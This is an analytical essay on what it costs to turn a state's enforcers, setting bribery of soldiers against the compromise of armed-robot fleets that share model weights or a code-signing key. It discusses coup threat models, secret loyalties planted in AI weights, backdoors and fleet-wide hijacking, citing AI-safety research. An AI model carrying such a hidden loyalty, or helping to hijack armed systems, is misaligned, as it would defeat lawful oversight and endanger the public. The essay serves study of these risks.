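# The cost of turning a state's enforcers: bribing people unit by unit or compromising a whole machine fleet at once

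## How enforcers are turned and how the cost is counted

Every state depends on people who will use or threaten force on its orders. Soldiers and police officers do most of this work, and outsiders and ambitious insiders have long tried to bribe them. Armed machines may come to do a growing share of it. Nobody can bribe a machine, but someone who gains control of the software that many machines share may be able to command them all. Replacing people with machines could therefore make a state's forces harder or easier to corrupt, depending partly on what it costs to bribe the people or compromise the machines.

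A besieger can enter a walled town with a garrison of 200 by bribing its commander to open the gate on an agreed night. The bribe covers only that garrison, so at the next town the besieger has to start again with another commander, who may have a different price or hang the messenger. If 10,000 armed robots patrol a capital and download their software from a single server, an intruder who sends them one forged update that they accept as genuine can have all 10,000 running the intruder's software by morning.

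An *enforcer* is a person or machine that applies force or the threat of force for a state, such as a soldier, a police officer or an armed robot. Enforcers have *turned* when they obey someone other than the lawful commander, or stand aside on that person's behalf. A garrison that lets a besieger in has turned, even if none of its soldiers attacks the town. A machine that merely stops working is *disabled*, not turned. For a plotter who only needs nobody to intervene, a crashed robot is about as useful as one that stands aside on orders, but it will do nothing for the plotter the next day. A *fleet* is a set of machines that run the same model or software, or take orders or updates from the same source, regardless of who owns them. Two police forces that rely on one supplier's update server therefore share a single fleet.

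### What the machines share

An AI model takes an input, such as a camera image or a typed order, and computes an output. The model's weights, a long series of numbers, determine which output each input produces. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* describes them as the parameters that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. The US telecommunications agency NTIA explains in its report on openly released models that training adjusts the weights over many examples, and that their final values determine how the model behaves.

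Copying one file of weights onto 10,000 robots produces 10,000 machines with the same dispositions. They won't all act the same way at the same time, since their surroundings differ and many models add some randomness when they pick an output. But two copies that receive the same input will respond in the same way, or at least have the same probability of giving each response. If someone has trained a hidden instruction into the weights, every copy carries it, and an input that fools one robot will probably fool the others. Human recruits vary more, because even those who trained under the same sergeant had different upbringings.

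A software update changes the code or weights on a machine already in service. Anyone can write one, so the machine usually relies on a digital signature to tell its maker's updates from a stranger's. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps. A developer writes the code and submits it to a signer, who holds two linked keys, in effect very long numbers: a private signing key that must stay secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for that exact piece of code. A verifier on the receiving machine checks the signature against the public key. If anyone has altered the code since it was signed, the check fails.

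All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and theft of the key is the first threat that Cooper and colleagues list. The lawful maker never approved an update signed with a stolen key, but the signature is mathematically valid, so every machine that checks it will accept it. Some systems require two or more trusted people to approve each signature, which makes the thief's job harder, though a plotter might pay those people. Such a payment counts towards the cost of the compromise route, because it turns the machines by giving the plotter control of something they have in common.

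### Where the question comes from

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's February 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what happens when one autonomous weapon fails and others of its type share the fault. A passage that Gizmodo printed describes "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces, and gives hacking as one possible cause. Scharre was more concerned with accidents and loss of control than with loyalty.

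The question of loyalty came up that December in a popular article for the World Economic Forum, Roberts's *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots*. Roberts asked whether a real military machine could be "encouraged, reprogrammed or hacked to defect", and compared this to human defectors such as Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British. The closest real case in the article is an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011. Iran said it had lured the aircraft with false GPS signals, but American experts doubted it. Either way, Iran gained one aircraft to study and copy, not a fleet that had changed sides. Roberts suggested that fully autonomous machines should be immune to hacking once on a mission because they need no outside signals. Even if that is right, they would still carry anything someone had put into their software beforehand.

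Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers' reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been a check on power. Machines that replace soldiers could remove that check if they are loyal to one person or a small group. A military might buy robots designed to obey the head of state even against the law. A developer might plant a secret loyalty that no test detects. Or an attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else might break into many systems at once, disabling some and seizing the rest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this last path is less far-fetched than it sounds, because one developer's AI may end up designing most military systems and repeating the same flaws in them. They also wrote that military systems at the time were not autonomous or widespread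 enough for hacking to produce a coup.

Robots that obey the head of state by design fall outside the definition of *turned*, at least while the head of state is their lawful commander. Nobody has to bribe anyone or break into anything, so there is no cost to calculate. Comparing bribery with compromise therefore leaves out this danger, which takes up a good part of the Forethought report. The definition does cover secret loyalties and hacking.

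In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list the takeover of automated militaries among many problems that very fast AI progress might bring. They mention political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberwar as possible means. In a footnote, they say a cyberattack should especially appeal to an enemy because it can hand over a military's power as well as disable it. They give no example of this, and disabling the machines is surely easier, because a plotter who wants to use them has to keep them working and get them to take new orders. They also note that copying can help whoever is already in charge, since a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and go on replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

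### The cost of each enforcer turned

The measure that allows a comparison is a ratio:

cost per enforcer turned = expected spending ÷ expected number of enforcers turned

Both quantities are averages over every attempt, including failures. A failed attempt turns nobody but still costs money, so its expense is added to the cost of the successful ones.

For bribery, suppose that approaching a soldier costs a (finding the right person, hiring a go-between, arranging a safe meeting), that the soldier agrees with probability p, and that a soldier who agrees receives b. Approaching n soldiers costs n(a + pb) on average and turns np of them, so that

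cost per soldier turned = n(a + pb) ÷ np = b + a/p

The cost per turned soldier doesn't depend on how many soldiers the plotter wants. If the bribe (b) is $5,000, each approach (a) costs $500 and one soldier in four agrees (p = 0.25), each turned soldier costs $7,000. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. A plotter who has to pay in advance also pays the soldiers who take the money and do nothing, which raises the cost per turned soldier to (a + b)/p, or $22,000. The formula leaves out the risk that somebody reports the offer. A single report can end the whole scheme, and the chance of one rises with every approach.

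For a compromise, let F be the cost of an attempt, q its chance of success and N the number of machines in the fleet. The plotter spends F and turns N machines with probability q, and otherwise turns none:

cost per machine turned = F/(qN)

A success takes 1/q attempts on average and so costs F/q, which the plotter can spread over N machines. If an attempt costs $20 million and succeeds one time in twenty, a success costs $400 million on average, or $40,000 per robot in a fleet of 10,000. If the state buys 100,000 robots instead, the same attack costs $4,000 per robot. In practice F may well rise with N, since a state with more at stake should guard its fleet better. Some machines will also be switched off or behind on their updates, so N should count only the machines that a compromise reaches.

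Both formulas divide the expected cost of an attempt by the product of its chance of success and its reach, which is the number of enforcers that one success turns. Bribing a lone soldier has a reach of one, while bribing the garrison's commander has a reach of 200. A large bribe to the commander can therefore be cheap per enforcer, but turning the next garrison requires another bribe.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) makes a similar distinction for internet crime, between scalable attacks, whose costs are "almost independent of the number of users attacked", and non-scalable ones, which take effort for each user. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, then C(2N) = 2C(N) for a non-scalable attack, while for a scalable one C(2N) is less than 2C(N), and often barely more than C(N). Cormac Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million messages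 that brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, the same money would pay for someone on the minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 targets.

Reaching people is different from persuading them, though. At the response rate that Herley quotes for pharmaceutical spam, 8 in 100 million, a mailing of about 350 million messages finds 28 buyers, at $100 each. Each recipient decides separately, and nearly all of them ignore the message. In a robot fleet, machines that check one signature against one public key all give the same result, so the plotter needs to succeed only once. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) describes flaws that open a whole class of systems at once. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if the lock is of the same design, whereas a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock can yield a card that opens every room.

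Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), cautions against assuming that such attacks are easy to find. Most types of attack do not scale, because they need knowledge of the particular target, physical closeness to it, or a step that nobody can automate. Those that do scale are hard to hide, and they alert defenders. Herley also insists that an attacker's costs include the work of using what the attack gains. Thieves steal bank passwords in bulk, for example, but can turn only a minority of them into money. For a fleet, F must likewise include the work of commanding the robots after the break-in.

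### Cost per head, total bill and frequency

Discussions of corruptible forces easily confuse the cost of turning each enforcer, the total cost of seizing power, and how often seizures happen. A low cost per enforcer does not mean that the total is low, and neither cost indicates how often to expect a seizure.

The total cost depends on how many enforcers a plotter needs, and that number can be small. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains such cases using the work of Naunihal Singh, who wrote a book on military coups. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a small force that appears to have won already may meet no resistance. Davidson thinks the same could hold for machines,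 and that having 10% of them secretly loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

At the hypothetical price of $7,000 each, bribing 60 soldiers costs $420,000. Successfully compromising the hypothetical fleet costs $400 million on average, whether the plotter needs 60 robots or all 10,000, because the fleet can't be compromised in part. If the state enlarges the fleet to 100,000 robots, the total stays at $400 million and the cost per robot falls to $4,000, well below the price of a soldier. The coup still costs nearly a thousand times as much as one that needs only 60 soldiers. Sixty soldiers are enough only if everyone else stands aside, and a plotter who had to defeat the rest of the army would need to bribe more soldiers, which would change the comparison.

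How often attacks succeed is harder to estimate. A plotter who spends exactly $20 million on bribes turns about 2,860 soldiers, give or take a hundred or so if each decides independently and nobody reports the offer. If the plotter instead spends it on one attempt against the fleet of 10,000 robots, there is a 95% chance of turning none and a 5% chance of turning them all. The average is 500 robots, but no single attempt produces that result. Schneier compares the two patterns to burglary, which hits one house or another over a year, and flooding, which hits the whole neighbourhood or none of it. Unlike floods, attackers study the defences, and once they find a flaw they can use it again until someone repairs it, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that a fleet is safe.

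How often anyone tries to turn enforcers also depends on the value of the target. Herley argues that most internet users escape harm because attackers need to make a profit, and the average account is not worth an hour's work. By the same reasoning, that protection disappears as the value of the target grows without limit. Control of a country is not infinitely valuable, but it is worth enough that a plotter could accept many expensive failures.

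## What it costs to bribe soldiers and police one at a time

The lowest bribe a real soldier would accept depends on what they would lose if caught, how likely they are to be caught, how much it would hurt to betray their own side, and whether the briber will pay. The $5,000 in the earlier arithmetic was an invented figure.

A soldier whom the army dismisses for taking a bribe loses the pension and any pay above what other work would bring. Call that loss L. Prison or execution may follow, and S is the sum the soldier would give to avoid it. Both losses arise only if the authorities catch the soldier, which happens with probability c. The moral and social cost, M, covers shame and the contempt of anyone who guesses, and the soldier bears it even if no court ever learns of the bribe. Finally, r is the chance that the briber pays as promised. If a soldier who is caught keeps none of the money,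 accepting a bribe b brings in (1 − c)rb on average and costs c(L + S) + M. The lowest bribe worth taking is therefore

lowest bribe = [c(L + S) + M] ÷ [(1 − c)r]

Suppose a soldier earns $10,000 a year more than any other employer would pay and has 20 years left to serve, so that L is $200,000, ignoring interest. Suppose also that S is $300,000, M is $10,000, the chance of getting caught is 10% and the chance of payment is 80%. The lowest acceptable bribe is then about $83,000. Doubling the chance of getting caught would raise it to $172,000, halving the chance of payment would raise it to $167,000, and doubling the soldier's pay advantage would raise it only to $111,000. These figures are also invented, and a soldier who dislikes risking prison would ask for more.

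M probably varies most from person to person. Some soldiers would refuse any sum. Others already want to leave or would like to see the government fall, so their M is below zero and they may do what the briber wants for free.

The formula gives the lowest bribe a soldier would accept. The actual bribe may be anything between that amount and the most that the soldier's help is worth to the briber, so a recorded price depends as much on how badly the briber needs the help as on the soldier's scruples.

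### What higher pay can do

Two Chicago economists worked out the part of the price that comes from wages. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and monitoring them, so that a dishonest one risks losing a job worth keeping. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an MIT course, reduces the model to a wage w, an outside wage v, a bribe and a chance of detection. An officer who refuses the bribe earns w. One who accepts earns w + b if nobody notices and v if somebody does. With c as the chance of detection, the two choices are equally good when

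b = c(w − v) ÷ (1 − c)

This is the minimum bribe from the formula above, assuming that dismissal is the only punishment, the recipient has no moral objection to taking the bribe, and the briber always pays. Rearranging it gives the pay premium a state needs to deter a bribe of a given size: w − v = b(1 − c) ÷ c. If the state catches one offender in ten, the premium must be nine times the bribe.

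The premium can be spread over a whole career, because a dismissed officer loses all the remaining years of it. Deterring a $5,000 bribe at those odds takes a total of $45,000, or $2,250 a year over 20 years. Officers close to retirement have few years of the premium left to lose, so Becker and Stigler wanted part of the reward paid as a pension, which a corrupt officer would forfeit. They also suggested that recruits post a bond on joining, so that the premium would not be a gift from taxpayers, though the people who usually enlist as privates could seldom raise the money.

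The premium protects the state much less against the large bribes a coup plotter might offer. If a plotter offers ten years' pay and the soldier expects a 10% chance of getting caught, the soldier's job would have to be worth 90 years' pay more than the alternative to deter him, which no army can arrange. At a 50% chance, a premium of ten years' pay is enough, and a good salary and pension might approach that. The state also has to pay the premium to everyone in the force, while the plotter pays only the people he needs.

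A state could instead punish disloyalty savagely and spend less on both pay and monitoring. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that James Mirrlees derived this "burn them in oil" result from certain models of employment in 1974, and that fairness concerns and constitutional limits stop governments from acting on it. Wartime armies have fewer such limits. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, made defection punishable by death, but more than 194,000 people still came over under the government's amnesty, according to Koch's history for the RAND Corporation, *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (1973). The threat was weaker for anyone who reached government territory, though Koch notes that the hamlets built for defectors remained vulnerable to reprisals.

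If Becker and Stigler are right, forces on very low pay should be cheap to bribe. Koch's history has a little evidence of this on the government's side, where low salaries at the reception centres for defectors led to corruption. The Viet Cong fit this less well. They lived in hardship, but a contemporary study that Koch quotes credited their organisers with higher standards of honesty than any comparable group in the country. Senior organisers rarely defected. Most had risen from peasant families to ranks that Vietnamese society would never have given them, and they doubted that the government side would match those ranks. In 1967 the government promised defectors jobs that suited their experience, but its officials did not want to reward old enemies. The army offered former Viet Cong officers an examination for equivalent rank, but by the end of 1971 none had volunteered to take it.

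Becker and Stigler's argument still holds if w and v stand for everything a job provides, including status. It would then predict that a poorly paid but respected force can cost more to corrupt than its payroll suggests, and that an army that humiliates its conscripts is cheap to corrupt at any wage. These cases are not a clean test of the argument, because no two of the forces differ only in pay.

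### Recorded prices

The best-documented offers are public rewards for military equipment. In April 1953 the US command in the Far East promised $100,000, about $1.2 million in today's money, for the first intact MiG-15, the Soviet-built jet that communist pilots were flying in Korea. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Story of the MiG-15bis on Display*, nobody had come forward when the truce took effect that July. American aircraft had dropped leaflets advertising the reward on airfields along the Yalu River, but according to *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026), the North Korean pilots were then in Manchuria and never saw them. In September a pilot named No Kum-Sok flew a MiG to Seoul. He had decided to escape long before and learned about the money only after landing. Kadena Air Base's *The MiG-15 and the Kadena Connection* adds that the US Air Force had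 set nothing aside for the reward but eventually paid him. The $100,000 was a real payment, but it was not the price of turning him, because he would have defected without it.

In April 2022, Ukraine adopted a price list for Russian soldiers who hand over working equipment. Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada introduces payments to Russian soldiers for military equipment transferred to Ukraine* lists $1 million for a combat aircraft and $500,000 for a combat helicopter. A soldier gets $100,000 for a tank and $10,000 for a military truck, according to Panfilovych in *A million dollars for a plane or a ship*. These rates follow the value of the machine, since a fighter pilot does not earn a hundred times as much as a truck driver. They also pay for a single delivery, after which the soldier never has to go back and pretend to be loyal. Maksim Kuzminov, a helicopter pilot, landed his Mi-8 in Ukraine in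 2023, and a spokesman for Ukrainian intelligence announced that he would receive $500,000, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine pays USD 500,000 to Russian pilot who surrendered with Mi-8 helicopter*. Gunmen killed Kuzminov in Spain the following February, so a defector's price still has to cover the risk of punishment after he leaves.

The lowest figures by far come from the Vietnamese amnesty programme, Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms"). Koch puts the cost per defector at $14 in 1963, $250 in 1967 and $350 in 1969. This money paid for processing, retraining and resettlement, not bribes. The figures also omit much of the programme's cost. In 1968 the whole programme cost $22.9 million and brought in 18,171 people, or about $1,260 each, partly because planners had budgeted for far more defectors than came. Officials also had to contend with counts inflated by false defectors, which make the cost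 per real defector look lower than it was.

Money seems to have had little to do with how many people defected. In the first quarter of 1967, 10,603 people defected, but only 2,541 did in the same months of 1968, during the communists' Tet Offensive. Defections peaked at 47,023 in 1969, as the government extended its control of the countryside. Koch traces most decisions to defect to hardship, war-weariness, worry about family and doubt that the Viet Cong would win. But in 1968 the government began paying third parties to bring defectors in, and Koch credits that scheme with much of the recovery in the Mekong Delta late that year.

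The CIA's cash payments in Afghanistan in 2001 are closer to ordinary bribery, though accounts of them often confuse enemies who changed sides with allies who needed funds. New Hampshire Public Radio (2005) reported that Gary Schroen, who led the first CIA team into the country, paid Afghan commanders $5 million in bribes. In his interview with PBS Frontline, *Gary C. Schroen* (2006), he describes giving sums such as $200,000 and $250,000 to the Northern Alliance, which was already at war with the Taliban, so those payments turned nobody. A book review in The Christian Century puts total cash outlays at $70 million, or about $2,000 for each Northern Alliance soldier, which it estimates was 20 times the average Afghan's cash income. Because those soldiers were already on the American side, the $2,000 figure is not a cost per enforcer turned.

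Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Operation Enduring Payouts*) that the going rate was $100,000 for a warlord and far less for lower commanders, and that some Taliban commanders took money to switch sides or go home. The review's figures imply an average cash income of about $100 a year, so $100,000 was a thousand years' income. It also paid for the warlord's followers, so the price per fighter was much lower. One warlord, Haji Mohammed Zaman, was angry to receive only $10,000 because he knew the Americans were offering $25 million for Osama bin Laden. His own income hardly mattered, because he judged the offer by what the Americans could pay.

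Paying a commander did not always secure his loyalty, because he could still take a bribe from the other side. At Tora Bora, the mountain refuge where American forces hoped to trap bin Laden that December, hundreds of al-Qaeda fighters apparently bought safe passage from commanders who were supposed to be helping the United States.

The best-known price is the one paid to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, in AD 193. After murdering the emperor Pertinax, the guards invited bids for the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid up to 20,000 sesterces per soldier, and the senator Didius Julianus then offered 25,000. The soldiers accepted Julianus's offer both because it was higher and because they feared Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax, according to the passage of Cassius Dio reproduced in Executed Today's *Plautianus, purple proximity*.

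Modern accounts disagree about how generous the bid was. RealClearHistory's *This Guard Killed Who It Was Sworn to Protect* (2022) puts it at about five years' pay, while The Generalist Academy's *Emperor auction* (2020) puts it at ten, based on a wage of 2,500 sesterces. RealClearHistory also says the money was never paid, but its account is unreliable elsewhere. It says an assassin crept in and beheaded Julianus, whereas the entry in De Imperatoribus Romanis, an encyclopedia of Roman emperors, records a death sentence from the senate. By then the guards had agreed to obey Septimius Severus, a rival general, and Julianus had reigned for 66 days. Becker and Stigler's premium could not have helped Pertinax, because once he was dead nobody had the authority to catch or dismiss the guards.

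Two Taiwanese officers accepted much less. Colonel Hsiang Te-en promised to surrender if China attacked, and signed a pledge of allegiance while serving on the front-line island of Kinmen. Taiwan News reported that he received NT$40,000 (US$1,270) a month and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison for making the promise and taking payments for information. The monthly sum was less than twice Taiwan's minimum wage at the time, and surely less than a colonel's salary. Chang Ming-che, an air force colonel, received NT$1.34 million between 2019 and 2023, or about US$8,500 a year, for recruiting spies and supplying intelligence, according to prosecutors cited by Focus Taiwan (2026). He was sentenced to 11 years.

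Both men had good careers to lose, so the formula can explain such prices only if they thought they were very unlikely to get caught. There is another reason to expect a low price in Hsiang's case. He might never have had to surrender, and if the day came he could still have changed his mind, since no court would enforce his deal with China.

At the other extreme, an American agent, Edwin Lopez, spent 16 months trying to persuade Bitner Villegas, the pilot of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to deliver Maduro to the United States. Goodman (2025), in *‘Are you crazy?’ ‘A little…’*, reports that Lopez promised to make Villegas very rich but apparently named no personal fee. Lopez later sent him a link to the announcement of a $50 million reward for Maduro's capture. Villegas refused and eventually blocked Lopez's number. He may have doubted that he would get the money, and Maduro had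 jailed even powerful allies whom he suspected of disloyalty, so the refusal does not show that $50 million was too little. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and L'Orient Today's *CIA source within the Venezuelan government helped locate Maduro* relays a New York Times report that a recruit inside the government had tracked his movements. The terms of that recruitment are unknown. A plotter who can use any of several people has to meet only the lowest price among them, rather than the price of one particular person.

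| Date | Payer and recipient | What the money was for | Sum | Offered or paid | Compared with annual pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 193 | Didius Julianus to each Praetorian guard | The throne | 25,000 sesterces | Promised, reportedly never paid | 5 to 10 times | RealClearHistory; The Generalist Academy |
| 1953 | United States to a MiG-15 pilot | An intact aircraft | $100,000 | Paid, to a pilot who had not heard of the offer | Unknown | Kadena Air Base |
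| 1963–69 | United States and South Vietnam, per defector | Processing, training and resettlement | $14, rising to $350 | Spent, but not as a bribe | Unknown | Koch |
| 2001 | CIA to an Afghan warlord | Help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda | $100,000 (going rate) | Paid | About 1,000 times average cash income | Los Angeles Times; The Christian Century |
| About 2020 | China to Colonel Hsiang | A promise to surrender, and information | NT$40,000 a month | Paid | Probably below 1 | Taiwan News |
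| 2019–23 | China to Colonel Chang | Recruiting spies and supplying intelligence | NT$1.34 million in total | Paid | Probably below 1 for each year | Focus Taiwan |
| 2022 | Ukraine to Russian soldiers | A combat aircraft | $1 million | Offered by law | Unknown | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 2023 | Ukraine to Maksim Kuzminov | A Mi-8 helicopter | $500,000 | Announced after he landed | Unknown | Euromaidan Press |
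| 2024–25 | US agent to Maduro's pilot | Delivering Maduro | No personal fee named; $50 million public reward | Refused | Unknown | Goodman |

These cases don't establish a standard price for a soldier. Most of the sums became public because a government advertised them, a court convicted somebody or a plan failed. Successful bribes that stayed secret are missing, and nobody can tell whether they were cheaper. Only the Roman bid was meant to win an armed unit over to a new ruler at home, and it came to several years' pay for each man.

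### The risk of asking

Most of the modern payers were beyond the reach of the state they targeted. Ukraine could publish its price list without worrying that a Russian pilot might report it to Moscow, but a plotter at home has to worry that a soldier might refuse and tell a superior. The *approach risk*, d, is the chance that a person who receives an offer will report it.

If each soldier decides independently and a single report ruins the plot, the plot survives one approach with probability 1 − d, two with probability (1 − d)², and n with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Even a low d wears a large plot down:

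| Approach risk (d) | 10 approaches | 100 approaches | 500 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |

At d = 1%, the plot's chance of surviving falls below 50% after 69 approaches. The risk depends on how many soldiers the plotter asks, which can be far more than the number who agree. In the earlier example, one soldier in four agreed, at a total cost of $7,000 each. Turning 60 soldiers would take about 240 approaches, and the plot would have a 9% chance of getting that far.

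This also changes the cost per enforcer. If the plotter has paid everyone by the time a report surfaces, failed plots cost as much as successful ones, and the cost per soldier becomes $7,000 divided by the plot's chance of survival. That is about $10,500 for a plot that needs ten soldiers, $78,000 for one that needs 60, and $390,000 for one that needs 100. These are upper limits, because plots that fail early waste less money, but the cost per soldier still rises with the size of the plot, since each additional offer puts everything already bought at risk. A plotter who fails may also not live to try again.

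The 1% is only an illustration, and d must differ greatly between forces. Someone who refuses an offer may not report it. Villegas exchanged about a dozen messages with Lopez before cutting him off, and it is unclear from Goodman's account whether Villegas told his superiors. After the refusal, an ally of the Venezuelan opposition published a photograph from the pilot's meeting with Lopez, and Venezuelans speculated that Maduro's men had taken the pilot in for questioning. Someone who fears such exposure has good reason to report an offer at once, but under a ruler who jails people on suspicion, admitting the conversation may also be dangerous.

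A state can try to raise d by rewarding reports. Becker and Stigler also proposed paying enforcers out of the penalties that offenders owe, and a bounty for a soldier who turns in a briber would apply the same idea inside the army. But it would also tempt soldiers to report bribes that nobody offered. The state's investigators can also make test offers, which lead soldiers to suspect that any offer is a trap. That raises c and with it the price of a real bribe.

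The formula understates a plot's chances for several reasons. If the plotter uses a go-between, the soldier may be unable to name anyone else, so a report loses the plotter one contact and the rest of the plot continues. If only one report in ten leads back to the plotter, a 1% risk per approach is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of surviving 500 approaches rises from under 1% to 61%. However, intermediaries take a cut, and each could become an informer. Reports also take time to reach someone who believes them, and a fast plot may be over by then. Bribing a commander reduces the number of people the plotter has to approach.

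Plotters also choose whom to ask. They presumably start with friends and people with grievances, for whom d is close to zero, and turn to strangers only when those run out. A small plot may therefore be much safer than the formula implies, and a plot that has to spread through a whole army may be riskier than its early success suggests.

In some forces hardly anyone reports bribes, because superiors take a share or because no authority remains to receive a report. The Praetorians held their auction openly, by shouting. In Kabul, car dealers told the Los Angeles Times that commanders were buying dozens of new vehicles with crisp $100 bills, which suggests the commanders did not fear informers.

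Silence of this kind also undermines the assumption that soldiers decide independently. Suppose a plotter thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody in an army would report a bribe, and a 50% chance that each soldier would report one with probability 2%. The average risk per approach is still 1%, but the chance of making 500 approaches without being reported is now 50%, almost all of it from the possibility that nobody would report a bribe.

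## How a few payments can turn many people

A plotter can turn many soldiers by paying only a few, because soldiers obey officers and watch one another for signs of who is going to win. Exploiting either habit can make bribery cheaper than in the calculations so far, where each soldier is bribed separately and turning twice as many costs at least twice as much. In some formal models of bribery, the price falls almost to nothing.

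### Buying the commander

Bribing a commander also wins over the soldiers who keep obeying him. If a general takes $1 million and brings over a division of 10,000, each soldier has cost $100. If only 1,000 follow him, each has cost $1,000, and the plotter also has 9,000 hostile soldiers nearby.

At Plassey in Bengal, in June 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000 under the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had secretly agreed to put Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, on the throne. Mir Jafar and two fellow plotters led most of the nawab's army between them, and during the battle their troops followed their lead and stood still. The nawab fled and Mir Jafar replaced him. The Company did not have to pay to turn these tens of thousands of soldiers. Instead, Mir Jafar had promised large sums to the Company and its officers.

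The French general Charles-François Dumouriez asked much more of his army in April 1793. After a defeat in the Austrian Netherlands, he made a truce with the Austrians and planned to march on Paris to overthrow the revolutionary government. When the war minister and four deputies came to remove him from command, he handed them to the Austrians. His troops refused to march. A battalion of volunteers fired on him, and he escaped to the Austrian lines with a small following. Dumouriez acted out of ambition and fear for his life rather than for money, but his troops would probably have refused the same orders from a bribed general.

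Two cases cannot establish a rule, but these suggest that a plotter can expect more from a bribed general when the army needs to stay in barracks than when it needs to storm a palace. Mir Jafar's soldiers only had to wait where they were. Soldiers do that on most days of a campaign, so they could have taken the order for caution until the battle was over. Dumouriez's soldiers could see that he wanted them to attack the government, which many of them had volunteered to defend.

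The general also needs the officers between him and the troops. If he has four battalion commanders, each with an 80% chance of going along, the chance that all four will is only 41%. He can improve the odds by sharing the bribe with them, but then he has to make four more offers, and any of the four may report him.

### Offers that cost nothing if everyone accepts

Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that bribing a group of officers who decide together can cost far less than bribing one.

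Suppose five officers hold a fortress and decide by majority vote whether to open the gate to a besieger. If the gate opens, each officer loses $100,000, however he voted. The besieger privately offers each officer $100 for voting to open, plus $100,000 if that vote is decisive. The promise of the larger sum is a *pivotal offer*, a bribe that the briber pays only if the recipient's action decides the outcome. Opening the gate takes three votes, so an officer's vote is decisive when exactly two of the other four vote to open.

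| Other officers voting to open | If this officer votes to open | If this officer votes against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Gate stays shut; he gains $100 | Gate stays shut; he gains nothing |
| 2 | Gate opens; he loses $100,000 and receives $100,100, a gain of $100 | Gate stays shut; he gains nothing |
| 3 or 4 | Gate opens; he loses $100,000 and receives $100, a loss of $99,900 | Gate opens; he loses $100,000 |

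Whatever the others do, an officer ends up $100 better off by voting to open, so all five vote to open. No single vote is then decisive, because the other four are on the same side, so the besieger pays $500 in total, while the officers together lose $500,000.

A lone commander facing the same loss would have wanted $100,000. The council is 200 times cheaper to bribe because no single member can keep the gate shut by refusing. The besieger needs to make offers to only four of the five officers, since one spare vote ensures that nobody is decisive. Dal Bó's own example is three neighbours voting on whether to sell a shared green to a property developer, but in a 2004 draft of the paper he explains that the result holds for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity.

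The scheme works only if the besieger can pay decisive votes differently from the rest. If he can promise only a flat sum for each vote to open, or a flat sum to chosen officers if the gate opens, he must fully compensate a bare majority to be sure of success, which costs about $300,000. A secret ballot limits him in this way because he can't see who voted which way.

### When everyone expects the others to give in

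Even flat bribes can be tiny if the recipients expect one another to accept. In *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) try to explain why legislators sell valuable laws so cheaply. In the 1790s, for instance, members of the Georgia legislature took about $1,000 each to sell 35 million acres of public land far below its market value. All but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election.

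In their example, five legislators vote on a law worth 14 to a lobbyist. A legislator who alone votes for it loses 5 because constituents are angry. If the law passes, each legislator loses 10, because voters punish the whole legislature. When all five expect the law to fail, the lobbyist must offer at least 5 to each of three legislators, or 15 in total, which is more than the law is worth. When all five expect it to pass, each will lose 10 anyway and may as well take a trivial bribe. An autocrat who bore the whole loss of 50 would refuse anything less than 50.

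Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the legislators believe about one another. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that "it is on forming expectations that the lobbyist should spend his money". They also argue that if the lobbyist can obviously afford to pay 5 to each of three legislators, the law must pass for almost nothing. That claim seems too strong, because a legislator who expects exactly two others to accept can save himself 10 by refusing, so he would turn down an offer of 5.

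Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, model that legislator. They calculate what a briber must spend to be certain of winning, even if the members settle on the stable pattern of voting that suits them best. The briber makes flat offers in public. Only the member knows the size of his or her own loss, which lies between zero and a known maximum.

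Take three officers, two votes needed, and losses spread evenly between zero and $100,000. Bribing only two of them costs $200,000, because each knows that his vote is needed and might have the maximum loss. Bribing all three costs less than half as much. Suppose officers accept if their loss is below some cutoff v, measured as a fraction of $100,000. An officer's vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For an officer right at the cutoff, accepting therefore carries an expected loss of

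v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

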